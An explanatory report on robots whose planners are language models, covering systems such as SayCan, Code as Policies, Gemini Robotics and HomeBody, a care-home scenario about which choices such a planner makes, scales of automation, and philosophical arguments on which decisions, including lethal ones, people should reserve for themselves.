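# Which decisions robots run by language models should not make

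## Robots, language models and the delegation of decisions

A robot run by a language model acts in the physical world and depends on a large language model to work out what people want from it. Developers train the model on large amounts of text, and it produces text, including plans and code. Many current models also take in images and video, which a robot's cameras can supply. When someone says "bring me something to drink", for example, the model turns the request into a list of steps that the robot's other software can carry out.

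People interpreted requests for earlier robots. Programmers decided in advance what the machine would do, operators chose when to start it, and users adapted their requests to its few commands. A language model does part of that work while the robot is running, so it also makes some choices, such as which task matters most, whose request to follow and when to stop. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers disagree about which of those choices people should keep.

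### The layers of a robot's software

Engineers usually divide a robot's software into layers. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) uses three, numbered from the body upwards. System 0 is motor control. It keeps a humanoid on its feet or moves an arm along a path, in a fast loop that does not wait for the layers above. System 1 contains the robot's skills (single actions it can already perform, such as "pick up the cup") and tools for recognising objects and plotting a path around obstacles. System 2 is the planner, which turns an instruction into a sequence of steps. In newer robots the planner is usually a language model, with supporting software that stores its memory and checks its results.

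Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a short instruction directly into robot movements, sit mostly in the skills layer. Their name makes them easy to confuse with the planner, and both can be built from a language model. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that one way to build a vision-language-action model is to train a language model further on data from robots. The planner decides whether to fetch a cup, and whether to do so before answering the door, while the vision-language-action model works out how to close the gripper around it.

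*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* shows how the layers handle a request to find the red cup and bring it to the dining table. The planner splits the request into locating, grasping, carrying and placing. It calls a recognition tool, then a grasping skill, then checks the camera image to confirm that the gripper holds the cup. If the user says she wanted the blue cup, the planner has to cancel the grasp, confirm that the arm has stopped, look again and make a new plan. If the grasping skill reports success while the camera shows the cup still on the shelf, the planner tries a different grip. Motor control holds the arm steady throughout and receives no information about which cup the user wants or why.

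At each turn, the planner can act, look again, ask the user, retry, change the plan or stop. A separate monitor detects sudden events, such as a person stepping into the robot's workspace, and can bypass the planner to slow or halt the motion under predefined safety rules. Even when a robot's planner is a language model, whoever wrote those rules still partly decides when it stops.

The boundaries between the layers are loose. A planner can skip the skills and send movement targets straight to motor control, or write a short program that does a skill's job. But the basic division is widespread. *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications* (Raptis, Kapoutsis and Kosmatopoulos, 2025), a review of thirty papers whose systems had run on physical robots, describes a common pattern in which the language model reasons about the task and breaks it down while conventional modules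 handle the movement.

Some roboticists doubt that the top layer matters much. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, told Communications of the ACM that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. Recent results count against that, at least in part. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose models with suitable supporting software matched or beat specially trained controllers on many robot benchmarks. Even if Brooks were right about movement, it would make little difference to the question of who decides, because even a clumsy robot on a hospital ward attends to one patient before another.

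### From a fixed program to "tidy this room"

The programmer of a factory arm that sprays car doors chooses its path, speed, paint and conditions for halting, probably months before it sprays any. If a door arrives crooked and the arm has no rule for crooked doors, a person has to step in. The US National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) calls such a system automated because it follows a rigid set of rules, and an operator makes any decision the rules leave out. It calls a system autonomous if the system formulates several courses of action by itself and selects one to reach the objective that people have set.

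The instruction "tidy this room" gives a household robot an objective and little else. It doesn't specify whether a half-built model on the carpet is mess or something a person is still working on, whether the robot may open a drawer to put things away, whether it should start while the baby is asleep next door, or how tidy is tidy enough. A fixed-program robot could not accept the request. Communications of the ACM gives the example of a cooking robot with a rigid, step-by-step plan, which could not act on a remark like "make it gluten-free". A language-model planner can accept both requests because it chooses the details that the speaker left out.

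Some of these choices are trivial. Others are higher-level decisions, which in the rest of this report means choices about what to do, for whom, in what order and with what trade-offs, rather than how to move. Anirudha Majumdar, a roboticist at Princeton, gave the magazine the example of someone asking a robot for a knife. The robot could move its arm the same way every time, but whether it should hand over the knife depends on the kind of knife, its purpose and the person asking, who might be a child.

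Delegation means giving a machine the authority to make a decision, which then takes effect unless someone intervenes. People can delegate on purpose, as when a family lets the robot choose the order of the chores. They can also delegate without noticing. Someone who tells the robot to "tidy this room" also lets it decide what to do with the half-built model there, which they may well not have seen. A reserved decision is one that, under a given view or rule, a human must make.

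Broader jobs involve more decisions that people delegate without noticing. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* divides the work that people might give a robot into four levels: a single action, a complete task, a workflow that coordinates several tasks, and a standing role. It illustrates them with a household breakfast. At the lowest level, a robot might fetch a bowl. At the highest, it might be in charge of breakfast every morning, and someone or something then has to decide what to serve, who eats first and what to do when the milk runs out, because nobody gives an instruction for each of these decisions.

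### Carrying out, recommending and settling

Arguments about robots often confuse three roles that a machine can have in a choice. A robot carries out a choice when Maria tells it to throw away the leftover rice in the fridge and it does so. It recommends a choice when it reports that the rice is four days old, suggests throwing it away, and leaves it there until she answers. It has the authority to decide when it clears old food from the fridge on its own assessment, without asking her.

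Skill at making a decision is different from the authority to make it. A thermostat controls when the heating comes on, though it has almost no skill. A language model might judge the safety of leftovers better than anyone in the house and still have no authority to throw them out. Evidence that a robot judges well is therefore primarily evidence about the quality of its recommendations, and giving it authority requires further argument. How much more is required is one of the main points in dispute. In practice the distinction can blur, because a recommendation that people always accept without checking works much like a decision.

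### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers drew up scales for delegating decisions to machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Fully autonomous machines were out of reach at the time, and they favoured giving operators modest computer help while leaving higher-level planning and decisions to people. They also set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The best-known version of the list, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, runs roughly as follows.

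| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
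| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Up to level 4, the computer at most recommends a choice. At level 5 it also carries out the choice, but only if a person approves it. From level 6 up, the computer's choice takes effect unless someone intervenes, which is delegation in the sense above.

The scale's weakness is that it has a single dimension. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so a person who used to make a choice may now have the job of checking the machine's choice.

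Sorting post shows why the stages matter. Suppose an elderly man has a robot that scans his letters, decides which are rubbish, bags those and puts the bag out once he agrees. On the ten-level scale this is level 5, a fairly cautious arrangement. His neighbour has a robot that lays out her letters for her to sort, then takes the unwanted ones to the recycling bin without asking and tells her afterwards. The trip to the bin is at level 7, so her robot looks more autonomous, even though she chose which letters to discard and his robot made that choice for him.

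But suppose one of the letters was about a hospital appointment. The man's robot decided whether to keep that letter at the analysis stage, and by the time he gave his approval, the bag was closed. The neighbour made that decision herself and let her robot decide only when to go to the bin. Giving each robot a single level of autonomy would rank the two households in the wrong order. It would also obscure the many separate decisions in a job like this, each of which could be at a different level. It is therefore more useful to ask which decisions a robot has taken over than how autonomous it is.

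### Human approval and human supervision

Two ways of keeping a person involved appear often in laws, company policies and research. Under human approval (level 5), the robot proposes an action and may not take it until a person agrees. Under human supervision, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This corresponds roughly to levels 6 and 7, provided the person learns of the action in time to interrupt it.

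Approval and supervision differ most when the person does nothing. If a nurse is called away while a robot is waiting for her approval to move a patient's walking frame, the frame stays where it is, but if she was supervising the robot instead, it moves the frame.

Approval takes time, so people can approve only some of what a robot does. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day and acting as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes daily. No one could approve all 10,000 movements, but a person could plausibly approve a few of the higher-level decisions behind them. Someone therefore has to choose which decisions need approval.

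### How far such robots had spread by late 2026

Rachman and colleagues describe most deployed robots as single-purpose machines for repetitive work, such as spray-painting. The International Federation of Robotics counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025. It also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped that year, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

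Humanoids are far fewer, though their numbers are growing quickly. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, according to Rachman and colleagues, and more than 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia published by Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research, another firm, counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). These figures are rough. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reported a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone.

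How the humanoids are used matters more here than their number. More than 60% of those in Counterpoint Research's half-year count went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. A robot that dances on a stage has few higher-level decisions to make. However, DIGITIMES reported that by the third quarter most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public places. Robots there meet people who never agreed to deal with one.

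Humanoid robots are only starting to enter homes. The company 1X planned to deliver its NEO humanoid to American households in late 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota*, noted that NEO would not be fully autonomous at first and that human operators would steer it, so a remote stranger would make the decisions for some jobs. These counts are broken down by maker and use, so they don't show how many robots have a language model as their planner.

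### Four views of the limits

Four views have emerged on which decisions humans must keep. The first is that certain decisions belong to humans however skilled the machine becomes. The second is that each decision should go to whoever makes it better, human or machine. The third is that people should delegate decisions only where they can control what the robot does and answer for the results. The fourth is that the people affected by the robot's decisions should choose which ones humans keep, though they may not all choose the same ones.

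## What the language model decides

The four views concern decisions that a planner makes while the robot is running. Early planners picked the next step from a list that engineers had written. Newer ones also choose the objects, set the amounts and decide when the job is finished.

### Choosing from a list of skills

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system in which Google's roboticists put a language model in charge of a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. They started from a weakness of language models, which have a lot of general information about kitchens but none about the one the robot is in. If someone spills a drink and asks for help, a model might recommend a vacuum cleaner when the room doesn't have one.

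SayCan's planner therefore doesn't write its own plan. It receives short descriptions of the robot's existing skills, such as "find a sponge", and estimates how likely each one is to be a useful next step. Separate software looks at the camera image and estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from where the robot is now. SayCan multiplies the two estimates:

score of a skill = probability that it is a useful next step × probability that it succeeds from here

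The first probability depends on the instruction and the steps already taken, and the second on the robot's current situation. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the steps taken, and scores every option again. It repeats this until "done" scores highest.

The table below uses invented numbers for three of the skills. The user has reported a spill, and no sponge is in view.

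| Skill | Useful next step | Succeeds from here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

Choosing by the product of the language model's score and the success estimate makes the robot look for a sponge. The language model alone would have it grasp at a sponge that isn't there, and the success estimates alone would send it to the apple. Once the sponge is in view, the two numbers for picking it up might rise to 0.80 and 0.85. Their product, 0.68, would then be the highest score, so the robot would choose that skill next.

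Several people shaped this choice before the robot moved. Ahn and colleagues drew up the list of 551 skills, covering 17 objects. Human raters watched videos of the robot's attempts and marked which had succeeded, and the success estimates came from training on those marks. The user then worded the request, and the language model interpreted it. When someone who had just exercised asked for a drink and a snack to recover, the robot brought water and an apple rather than, say, soda and chips. That was a sensible guess, though the user had not mentioned healthy food.

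In 2022, Ahn and colleagues tested a robot on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen where the robot had also trained, raters judged that it chose suitable skills for 84% of the instructions and completed 74%. In a real kitchen, it chose suitable skills for 81% and completed 60%. It did worst on the longest tasks, mostly because the language model, which also decided when a task was done, stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects.

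The formula has no term for harm. Ahn and colleagues assumed that a skill that fails makes no progress, so the score counts dropping a glass as no worse than dropping a sponge. The score also measures usefulness only against the instruction, so a bystander's needs do not affect it unless the instruction mentions them or the language model happens to take them into account.

### Writing the plan as code

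Later that year, *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) let the language model decide more. The model writes a short computer program, which the robot runs. Engineers supply functions for finding objects and moving the robot, along with a few example instructions and the code for each. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, the system has the model write that function too.

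In one example, the robot moves right until it sees an apple. The user then asks it to "do it again but faster, to the left, and with a banana". The language model writes a new program that reverses the direction, looks for a banana, and doubles the speed setting from 0.1 to 0.2. The user didn't say how much faster to go, so the model chose the speed. In an older robot, a programmer would have fixed the available speeds, or an operator would have set the speed with a dial. The model also wrote the stopping condition, which was only that a banana had come into view.

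This freedom made the robot more capable. Liang and colleagues ran simulated tests with coloured blocks and bowls, using kinds of instructions the examples had not covered. The programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks, while a planner that wrote its steps as ordinary sentences completed 64%.

Before running a program, the system checked that it did not import other software, use certain special variables or call either of two commands that execute further code. These checks protect the computer, but a program that pushed a wine glass off the table would pass them. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes every instruction is feasible, and that they could not tell in advance whether a program would be correct. A person can at least read the code, as with a conventional program, but in the procedure they describe, the robot runs it right after the automatic check.

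Robots still work this way. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes several successors, including NormCode, whose control logic and run records are open to inspection. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times. The model then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice. A planner like this writes some of its own standing rules, so if it noted that clearing the table first saves time, it may clear the next table too, whatever is on it.

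### A planner that directs a second model

Google DeepMind's robots divide the work between two models, a planner and a vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier version, gives the example "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". The planner looks up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, with the user's permission, and decides which clothes to take. It then sends the vision-language-action model an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". That model breaks the instruction into movements of a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and may break those into smaller motions, such as closing the gripper. Meanwhile, the planner checks whether the jacket is packed so that it can move on to the next item.

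The user in this example decides on the trip and whether the robot may see the itinerary. The planner decides what the user will wear there. The vision-language-action model decides how to hold the jacket. The programmers chose how to train and connect the two models but made no decision about jackets.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the planner that Google released in July 2026. Developers tell it which tools it may use, such as a vision-language-action model, navigation software or a web search, and give it live video, sound or text. The planner can plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This removes the pauses that earlier robots needed, which were annoying but gave a person nearby a moment to object. The models that control movement have also advanced. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's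 most capable vision-language-action model in November.

Gemini Robotics ER 2 also decides when a step is complete. Google tested this by having the model sort moments from videos into five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, which was better than competing models and the 20% expected from random guessing. It did better at finding the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. Its average error was just under a second, which is about a fifth of the coffee in a cup that takes five seconds to fill.

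The planner is now also partly responsible for stopping the robot when people are near. Hansen and Xu report that the model halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed only once the area was clear. In a conventional robot, a programmer would have set the distance at which a sensor stops the machine. Hansen and Xu also announced a benchmark that covers, among other things, whether a planner asks people for clarification.

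In *HumanCLAW* (2026), a model receives a goal such as "find a sofa and sit on it" and selects a skill and a setting for it more than once a second, or more than 300 times in five minutes. Nearly all of these selections are trivial, but they all have the same form, so a consequential one doesn't stand out.

### A planner that calls the skills itself

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot still needs a vision-language-action model between its planner and its skills. The Stanford and Caltech team connected GPT-6 Astra directly to the skills of a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and took the robot into a kitchen it had not seen before.

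The robot first explored with only the instruction that it was a kitchen robot and should look around, so Astra chose where to walk and what to look at. Astra then used the recordings to build a three-dimensional model of the room, which helps the planner reason about things out of view. It had five skills for the tasks themselves: navigating, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer, and taking something out of a drawer.

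In one task, a person asks the robot to gather the coffee bags in the middle and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that have gone bad. The person has decided that spoiled cartons should go, but the planner has to decide which cartons are spoiled and where to start. In the other task, the person says "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and also asks the robot to throw out the bad carton. The medicine is out of sight in a drawer, so the robot uses its stored images to work out which one. It hands over the medicine before dealing with the carton, which is the order most people would want, though the request doesn't specify one. If two patients lived in the house, it would be much harder to work out whose medicine "my medicine" meant.

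HomeBody has only five skills, compared with SayCan's 551, but its planner has more to decide. SayCan's engineers wrote the object into the skill, as in "pick up the apple", so the robot could pick up only the objects they had listed. HomeBody's picking skill works on whatever object the planner selects in the camera image.

A person can take back some of that choice by demonstrating the job. In *ATLAS* (2026), another general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, directs the same type of humanoid. One task is to walk to a sofa, pick up the trash on the way and put it in the bin. The robot learns from both the instruction and a video of a person, so the demonstrator can show it what counts as trash, at least for the items in the video.

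### A resident's room before lunch

Suppose a care home has a robot much like HomeBody, except that it can also listen and speak. At twenty to twelve, a care worker tells it to tidy Mrs Harris's room and help her get ready for lunch, then goes to another floor. Several letters are on the floor by her chair, and two pills are on the table. As the robot reaches for the first letter, Mrs Harris says "no". Then Mr Dunn, who lives across the corridor, calls out.

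The planner now has at least seven choices to make. Before buying this robot, the home might have owned a programmed one with a few fixed routines, such as collecting cups or leading residents to the dining room. The last column of the table shows who would have made each choice for the programmed robot.

| Choice | In Mrs Harris's room | Who settled it in a programmed robot |
|---|---|---|
| What the goal means | Whether "tidy" includes the letters | The programmer defined each routine, and staff picked one |
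| Which sub-goals to add | Whether to look for her glasses or offer her the pills | The programmer; the robot added nothing |
| Whose need comes first | Her lunch or Mr Dunn's call | Staff, who decided where to send the robot |
| What it may throw away or risk | The letters, the pills, a fall as she gets up | The programmer listed what it could handle, and staff dealt with the rest |
| Whether a refusal counts | Whether her "no" ends the job, part of it or nothing | The programmer gave the cancel button one meaning, and staff handled spoken refusals |
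| When to stop | Whether the room is tidy enough, or she is too upset to continue | The programmer set an end point, and anyone nearby could press stop |
| When to ask | Whether to call the care worker back | The programmer listed the faults that set off an alert |

**The goal and its sub-goals.** The care worker probably had a specific goal in mind, such as clearing a path to the door so that Mrs Harris doesn't trip. The planner has to infer this from only the words, the scene and whatever it learned in training about tidy rooms. It also has to work out what getting ready for lunch involves. A good carer would add several things that nobody mentioned, such as fetching her shoes and glasses. In the same way, the planner might reasonably infer that she should take the pills before she leaves, because many medicines are taken with meals. But the pills might be left over from yesterday, or a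 nurse might have told her to skip them, and offering them would then be a serious mistake.

**Priority.** SayCan's formula would probably have kept the robot in the room, because going to Mr Dunn wouldn't help carry out an instruction about Mrs Harris. A planner that receives live sound, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 can, would also receive his call and have to choose between responding and carrying on. He might have fallen, or he might call out every day at this time. The staff know which is more likely, but the robot may not have that information unless someone has provided it or the robot has kept a record of earlier days.

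**Loss and risk.** Some mistakes are harder to undo than others. If the robot stacks the letters on the wrong shelf, someone can move them, but if it puts them in a bin, they are lost once the cleaners empty it at noon. Mrs Harris could fall if the robot helps her to her feet, but she could miss a meal if it leaves her in the chair. A planner that scored its options as SayCan did would treat a failed attempt to steady her like a failed attempt to pick up an envelope. A newer planner can take the difference into account, but the care worker didn't say how much risk of a fall a hot lunch is worth, so someone still has to decide that.

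**Refusal.** SayCan handled negation poorly, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple, though Ahn and colleagues found that it did better when the language model first wrote out an explanation of the request. Mrs Harris's "no" is also ambiguous. She may mean that the robot should leave this letter, or all the letters, or that she doesn't want lunch, or she may be answering Mr Dunn. Even once the meaning is clear, the planner has to decide whether her refusal overrides what the care worker said, whereas the cancel button on a programmed robot worked the same way whoever pressed it.

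The language model decides when the robot stops. Early planners tended to stop too soon, which here would leave letters on the floor for Mrs Harris to slip on. A robot could also stop too late. If it measures its progress only by how the room looks, it could keep tidying while she grows more and more distressed.

**Asking.** In many systems, the planner decides whether to involve a person. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions for one such planner, which runs a service robot in tests of moving around a home. The planner must choose one action at a time from a short list that includes speaking, going to a place and switching a light. With each action, it fills in a form describing what it sees, what it has done and why it is taking this step. The form also has a field for whether the planner needs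 human input, which is set to "false" in the sample, and a field for its question, which is left empty. A planner that mistakes pills for sweets has no reason to ask for help.

The choice of whether to ask a person therefore differs from the other six, because it determines whether a person gets to make them. If the planner calls the care worker about the pills, the care worker can decide what to do, but without that call the care worker may never learn that there was a decision to make.

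The table makes the programmed robot look better than it is in one respect, because programmers sometimes settled a question without considering it. A cup-collecting robot without a microphone would roll past Mr Dunn's door whatever he shouted, and its programmer had probably never thought about anyone like him. But the staff listened for calls for help because they knew the robot could not hear them. They may stop listening if a new robot seems to notice such calls.

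People partly make these choices in advance, in more general terms. The model's developer trains it to respond in certain ways, the robot's maker writes its standing instructions, and the care home can add its own, such as never touching medicines. A clear rule about medicines would settle the matter of the pills. For most of the list, though, people set only a tendency, and its effect in a particular room can depend on which model the maker installed. When Ahn and colleagues replaced SayCan's language model with another of Google's, the share of suitable plans fell from 84% to 70%, with the same robot and the same skills. Huh and colleagues designed HomeBody so that its model is replaceable too. After a care home installs an overnight update, its robot could treat Mrs Harris's "no" differently in the morning, without anyone having decided that it should.

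### What still limits the planner

The oldest limit on what the language model can decide is the robot's list of skills. If a robot has no skill for opening a locked medicine cabinet, its planner cannot make it open one. Perception sets a similar limit, since a planner can't act on a label that the camera can't read. Liang and colleagues listed both as limitations of their own system.

A list of skills restricts a robot's movements much better than its decisions. A robot that can pick up a letter and put it down can file it in a drawer or drop it in the bin. The two actions differ only in the target, which the planner selects. The care home could remove the picking skill, but then the robot could not tidy. The home could instead go back to skills that name their objects, as SayCan's did, and leave out letters and pills. That would work, but the robot could then handle only the objects its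 makers had thought of.

The limit is also loosening, because general-purpose models increasingly manage without ready-made skills. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By its fifth attempt, the model had painted a remarkably good copy.

Other limits are valuable because they don't depend on the planner's judgement. Engineers can cap the force and speed of an arm so that it cannot grip Mrs Harris's wrist hard enough to injure her, even if the planner calls for it. The separate monitor can halt a robot when someone steps into its path. These limits guard against collisions and crushing, but they would not stop a robot from throwing away a letter from the hospital, which takes very little force.

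A stop button covers more cases, since a person can press it for any reason. But it only works if someone within reach has noticed that something is wrong. The care worker is on another floor, and Mrs Harris may not know where the button is or may be unable to reach it from her chair. Cutting the power could also make her fall if she is halfway to her feet and leaning on the robot's arm.

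## The case that some decisions belong to humans whatever the machine's skill

Suppose a nurse and a robot would both decide, on the same evidence, to lock Mrs Harris's door at night, and are right equally often about such decisions. If only the results matter, the care home can leave the decision to either. People who hold the first of the four views would still want the nurse to make it, because they think that for some decisions it matters who decides as well as how things turn out.

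In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He thinks that people who have no answer to the moral question can only wait to see whether programmers succeed. Defenders of the view that some decisions belong to humans therefore need an argument that would still hold if machines became better than any human at making them. They have offered four main arguments, mostly about killing and punishment.

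### Judgement and calculation

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that held typed conversations, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. It disturbed him that people credited the program with understanding. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but argued that computers should never make important decisions. His argument runs roughly like this:

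1. Calculating means following a procedure to an answer. Judging means working out what matters, which takes compassion and wisdom.
2. People gain compassion and wisdom by living a human life, with a body, an upbringing and other people to care about.
3. A computer has no such life.
4. Therefore a computer should not make decisions that need judgement, however well it calculates.

The line between calculating and judging was easier to draw in 1976, when programmers wrote out every step. To decide whether the letters on Mrs Harris's floor are rubbish, a language-model planner relies instead on its training text, much of which is about what people treasure and regret losing. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good has to make moral judgements of its own. If that is right, a robot that understands "tidy this room" has to make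 some judgements itself, and people can only reserve others for themselves.

ELIZA is still a useful warning because it shows how little fluency it takes to convince people. A model can write movingly about the fear of falling even if it has never had a body that could fall. But second-hand knowledge can be good, and a midwife who has never given birth may be excellent at her job. Weizenbaum could answer that she has at least felt pain and fear, which a computer has not.

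If a robot's not having lived a human life matters because it leads to worse judgements, then Weizenbaum's argument is about skill. It would fail for a robot that handled residents' fears as well as the best nurse, even with only second-hand knowledge. To hold whatever the machine's skill, the argument also needs the premise that people deserve to have certain decisions about them made by someone who shares their condition. The arguments from dignity and from role reversal are both attempts to supply that premise.

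### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took up the question of robots that kill. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, defined them as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In a statement that Lawfare published, he contrasted them with drones, which still had a person deciding whether to use lethal force. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes his reason for objecting: "Machines lack morality and mortality", and so should not have power over human life and death. Together with Asaro's paper, this gives the following argument:

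1. Nobody may kill a person without first considering whether that person's life should be taken.
2. Only someone who grasps what a life is can give it that consideration.
3. A machine, which cannot die and has no moral sense, does not grasp what a life is.
4. Therefore nobody may give a machine the authority to kill, however accurately it picks its targets.

Asaro illustrates this consideration with the laws of war. A civilian loses protection from attack by taking a direct part in the fighting, and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three tests for whether an act counts. The act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side at the other's expense. A soldier who sees a woman loading crates onto a truck has to work out what is in the crates, where they are going and whether she has any choice. Asaro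 contrasts this with chess, where the rules need no interpretation.

Language models have made two of Asaro's claims doubtful. He wrote that autonomous systems would have to be programmed in advance and could learn very little at best, and that no known system could draw insight from conflicting points of view. But he also insisted that even a machine "measurably better than human performance" would need human review before it used lethal force. In his account, military authority passes down from one responsible person to another, and whoever passes it on must oversee the person who receives it. A machine cannot take a place in that chain because it is not responsible for anything. If it identifies civilians better than soldiers do, he argues, it should advise the soldiers.

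That would limit the machine to making recommendations, but more people could die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine acting alone would wrongly kill 20 civilians in a thousand strikes, while soldiers advised by the same machine would kill 30 because they sometimes reject good advice. Ten more civilians would then die so that a human could make the decision, and it is hard to see how that respects their dignity. Asaro's best reply is that the gap may be small. Soldiers make many of their worst mistakes out of fear and under pressure, and remote control removes much of that fear and pressure while leaving the decision to fire to a human.

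Landmines are another test. A mine kills whoever steps on it and understands nothing. Asaro counts mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons, so he can consistently object to both. His position is harder to defend against a mine that could distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else, which was imagined by the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), themselves critics of autonomous weapons. It would choose whom to kill without understanding what a life is, whereas an ordinary mine doesn't choose. They thought this counted against the smarter mine, but that its ability to spare civilians counted in its favour. It would be perverse to bury ordinary mines instead of smarter ones in a field where children play, for the sake of the children's dignity. In this case, at least, saving lives can outweigh the objection.

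Soldiers don't always respect dignity either. One who fires without thinking at a shape in a doorway gives the person there no more consideration than a mine would. He also fails Asaro's standard, which requires the human to have enough time, training and information, and to answer for the decision. Asaro says that a badly trained person who approves a stream of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. The soldier still differs from a machine because he could have stopped to think and had a duty to, so the dead person's family can say that he wronged them. That difference matters more to the living than to the person he killed.

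Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. Sharkey therefore advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons also dehumanise the people who use them, because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint wears away. If so, an army with very accurate weapons could still become more willing to kill. But evidence about how armies behave could count against this prediction.

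### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser based their own objection on motives. Imagine a sociopath who joins the army and follows the laws of war perfectly. He spares civilians because the rules say so, and their suffering means nothing to him. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even if he never made a mistake. The three philosophers think that an autonomous weapon is like this soldier:

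1. In decisions about life and death, acting rightly includes acting for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must take something to be a reason, for example by believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. A machine does not take anything to be a reason.
4. Therefore, even when a machine kills only legitimate targets, something is morally wrong with its doing so, and this counts against letting it decide.

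An obvious objection is that armies already contain sociopaths. They replied that foreseeing that a few will get through recruitment is very different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to war. This seems right, though it also shows how modest their conclusion is. They held that their own objection to using the machines always applies but can be outweighed, for instance if the machines made far fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers, so they did not argue for an absolute ban.

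People who hold this view disagree about whether enough skill could justify handing a decision to a machine. Purves and colleagues think it could, although something would still be lost. Asaro says that where the state decides about a person's rights, no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a human.

Language models make it harder to defend the premise that a machine does not take anything to be a reason. In 2015 the three philosophers had in mind narrow machines that could not play chess or pass for human in conversation. A robot's planner today can be made to record why it takes each step. If the robot puts Mrs Harris's letter back and records that she objected, it appears to have acted for a good reason.

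The model might have written the same sentence whatever led it to put the letter back, so the sentence may not show why it did. Someone could test whether her refusal made the difference by running the scene again without her "no" and seeing whether the robot picked up the letter and filed it. But a thermostat also responds to differences in temperature, and nobody thinks it has reasons for turning the heating on. Purves and colleagues require something more, such as a belief, or being struck by a consideration. It is unresolved whether a language model has anything of that kind, so their premise is now an open question.

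Purves and colleagues also made a second argument, which has held up less well. Many philosophers think morality can't be reduced to a list of rules, because hard cases always need judgement. Purves and colleagues inferred that a machine running on rules would make moral mistakes. Developers do write some rules for language models, but the models learn mostly from examples, as people do. The philosophers may be right about rules, but it doesn't follow that these models must judge badly.

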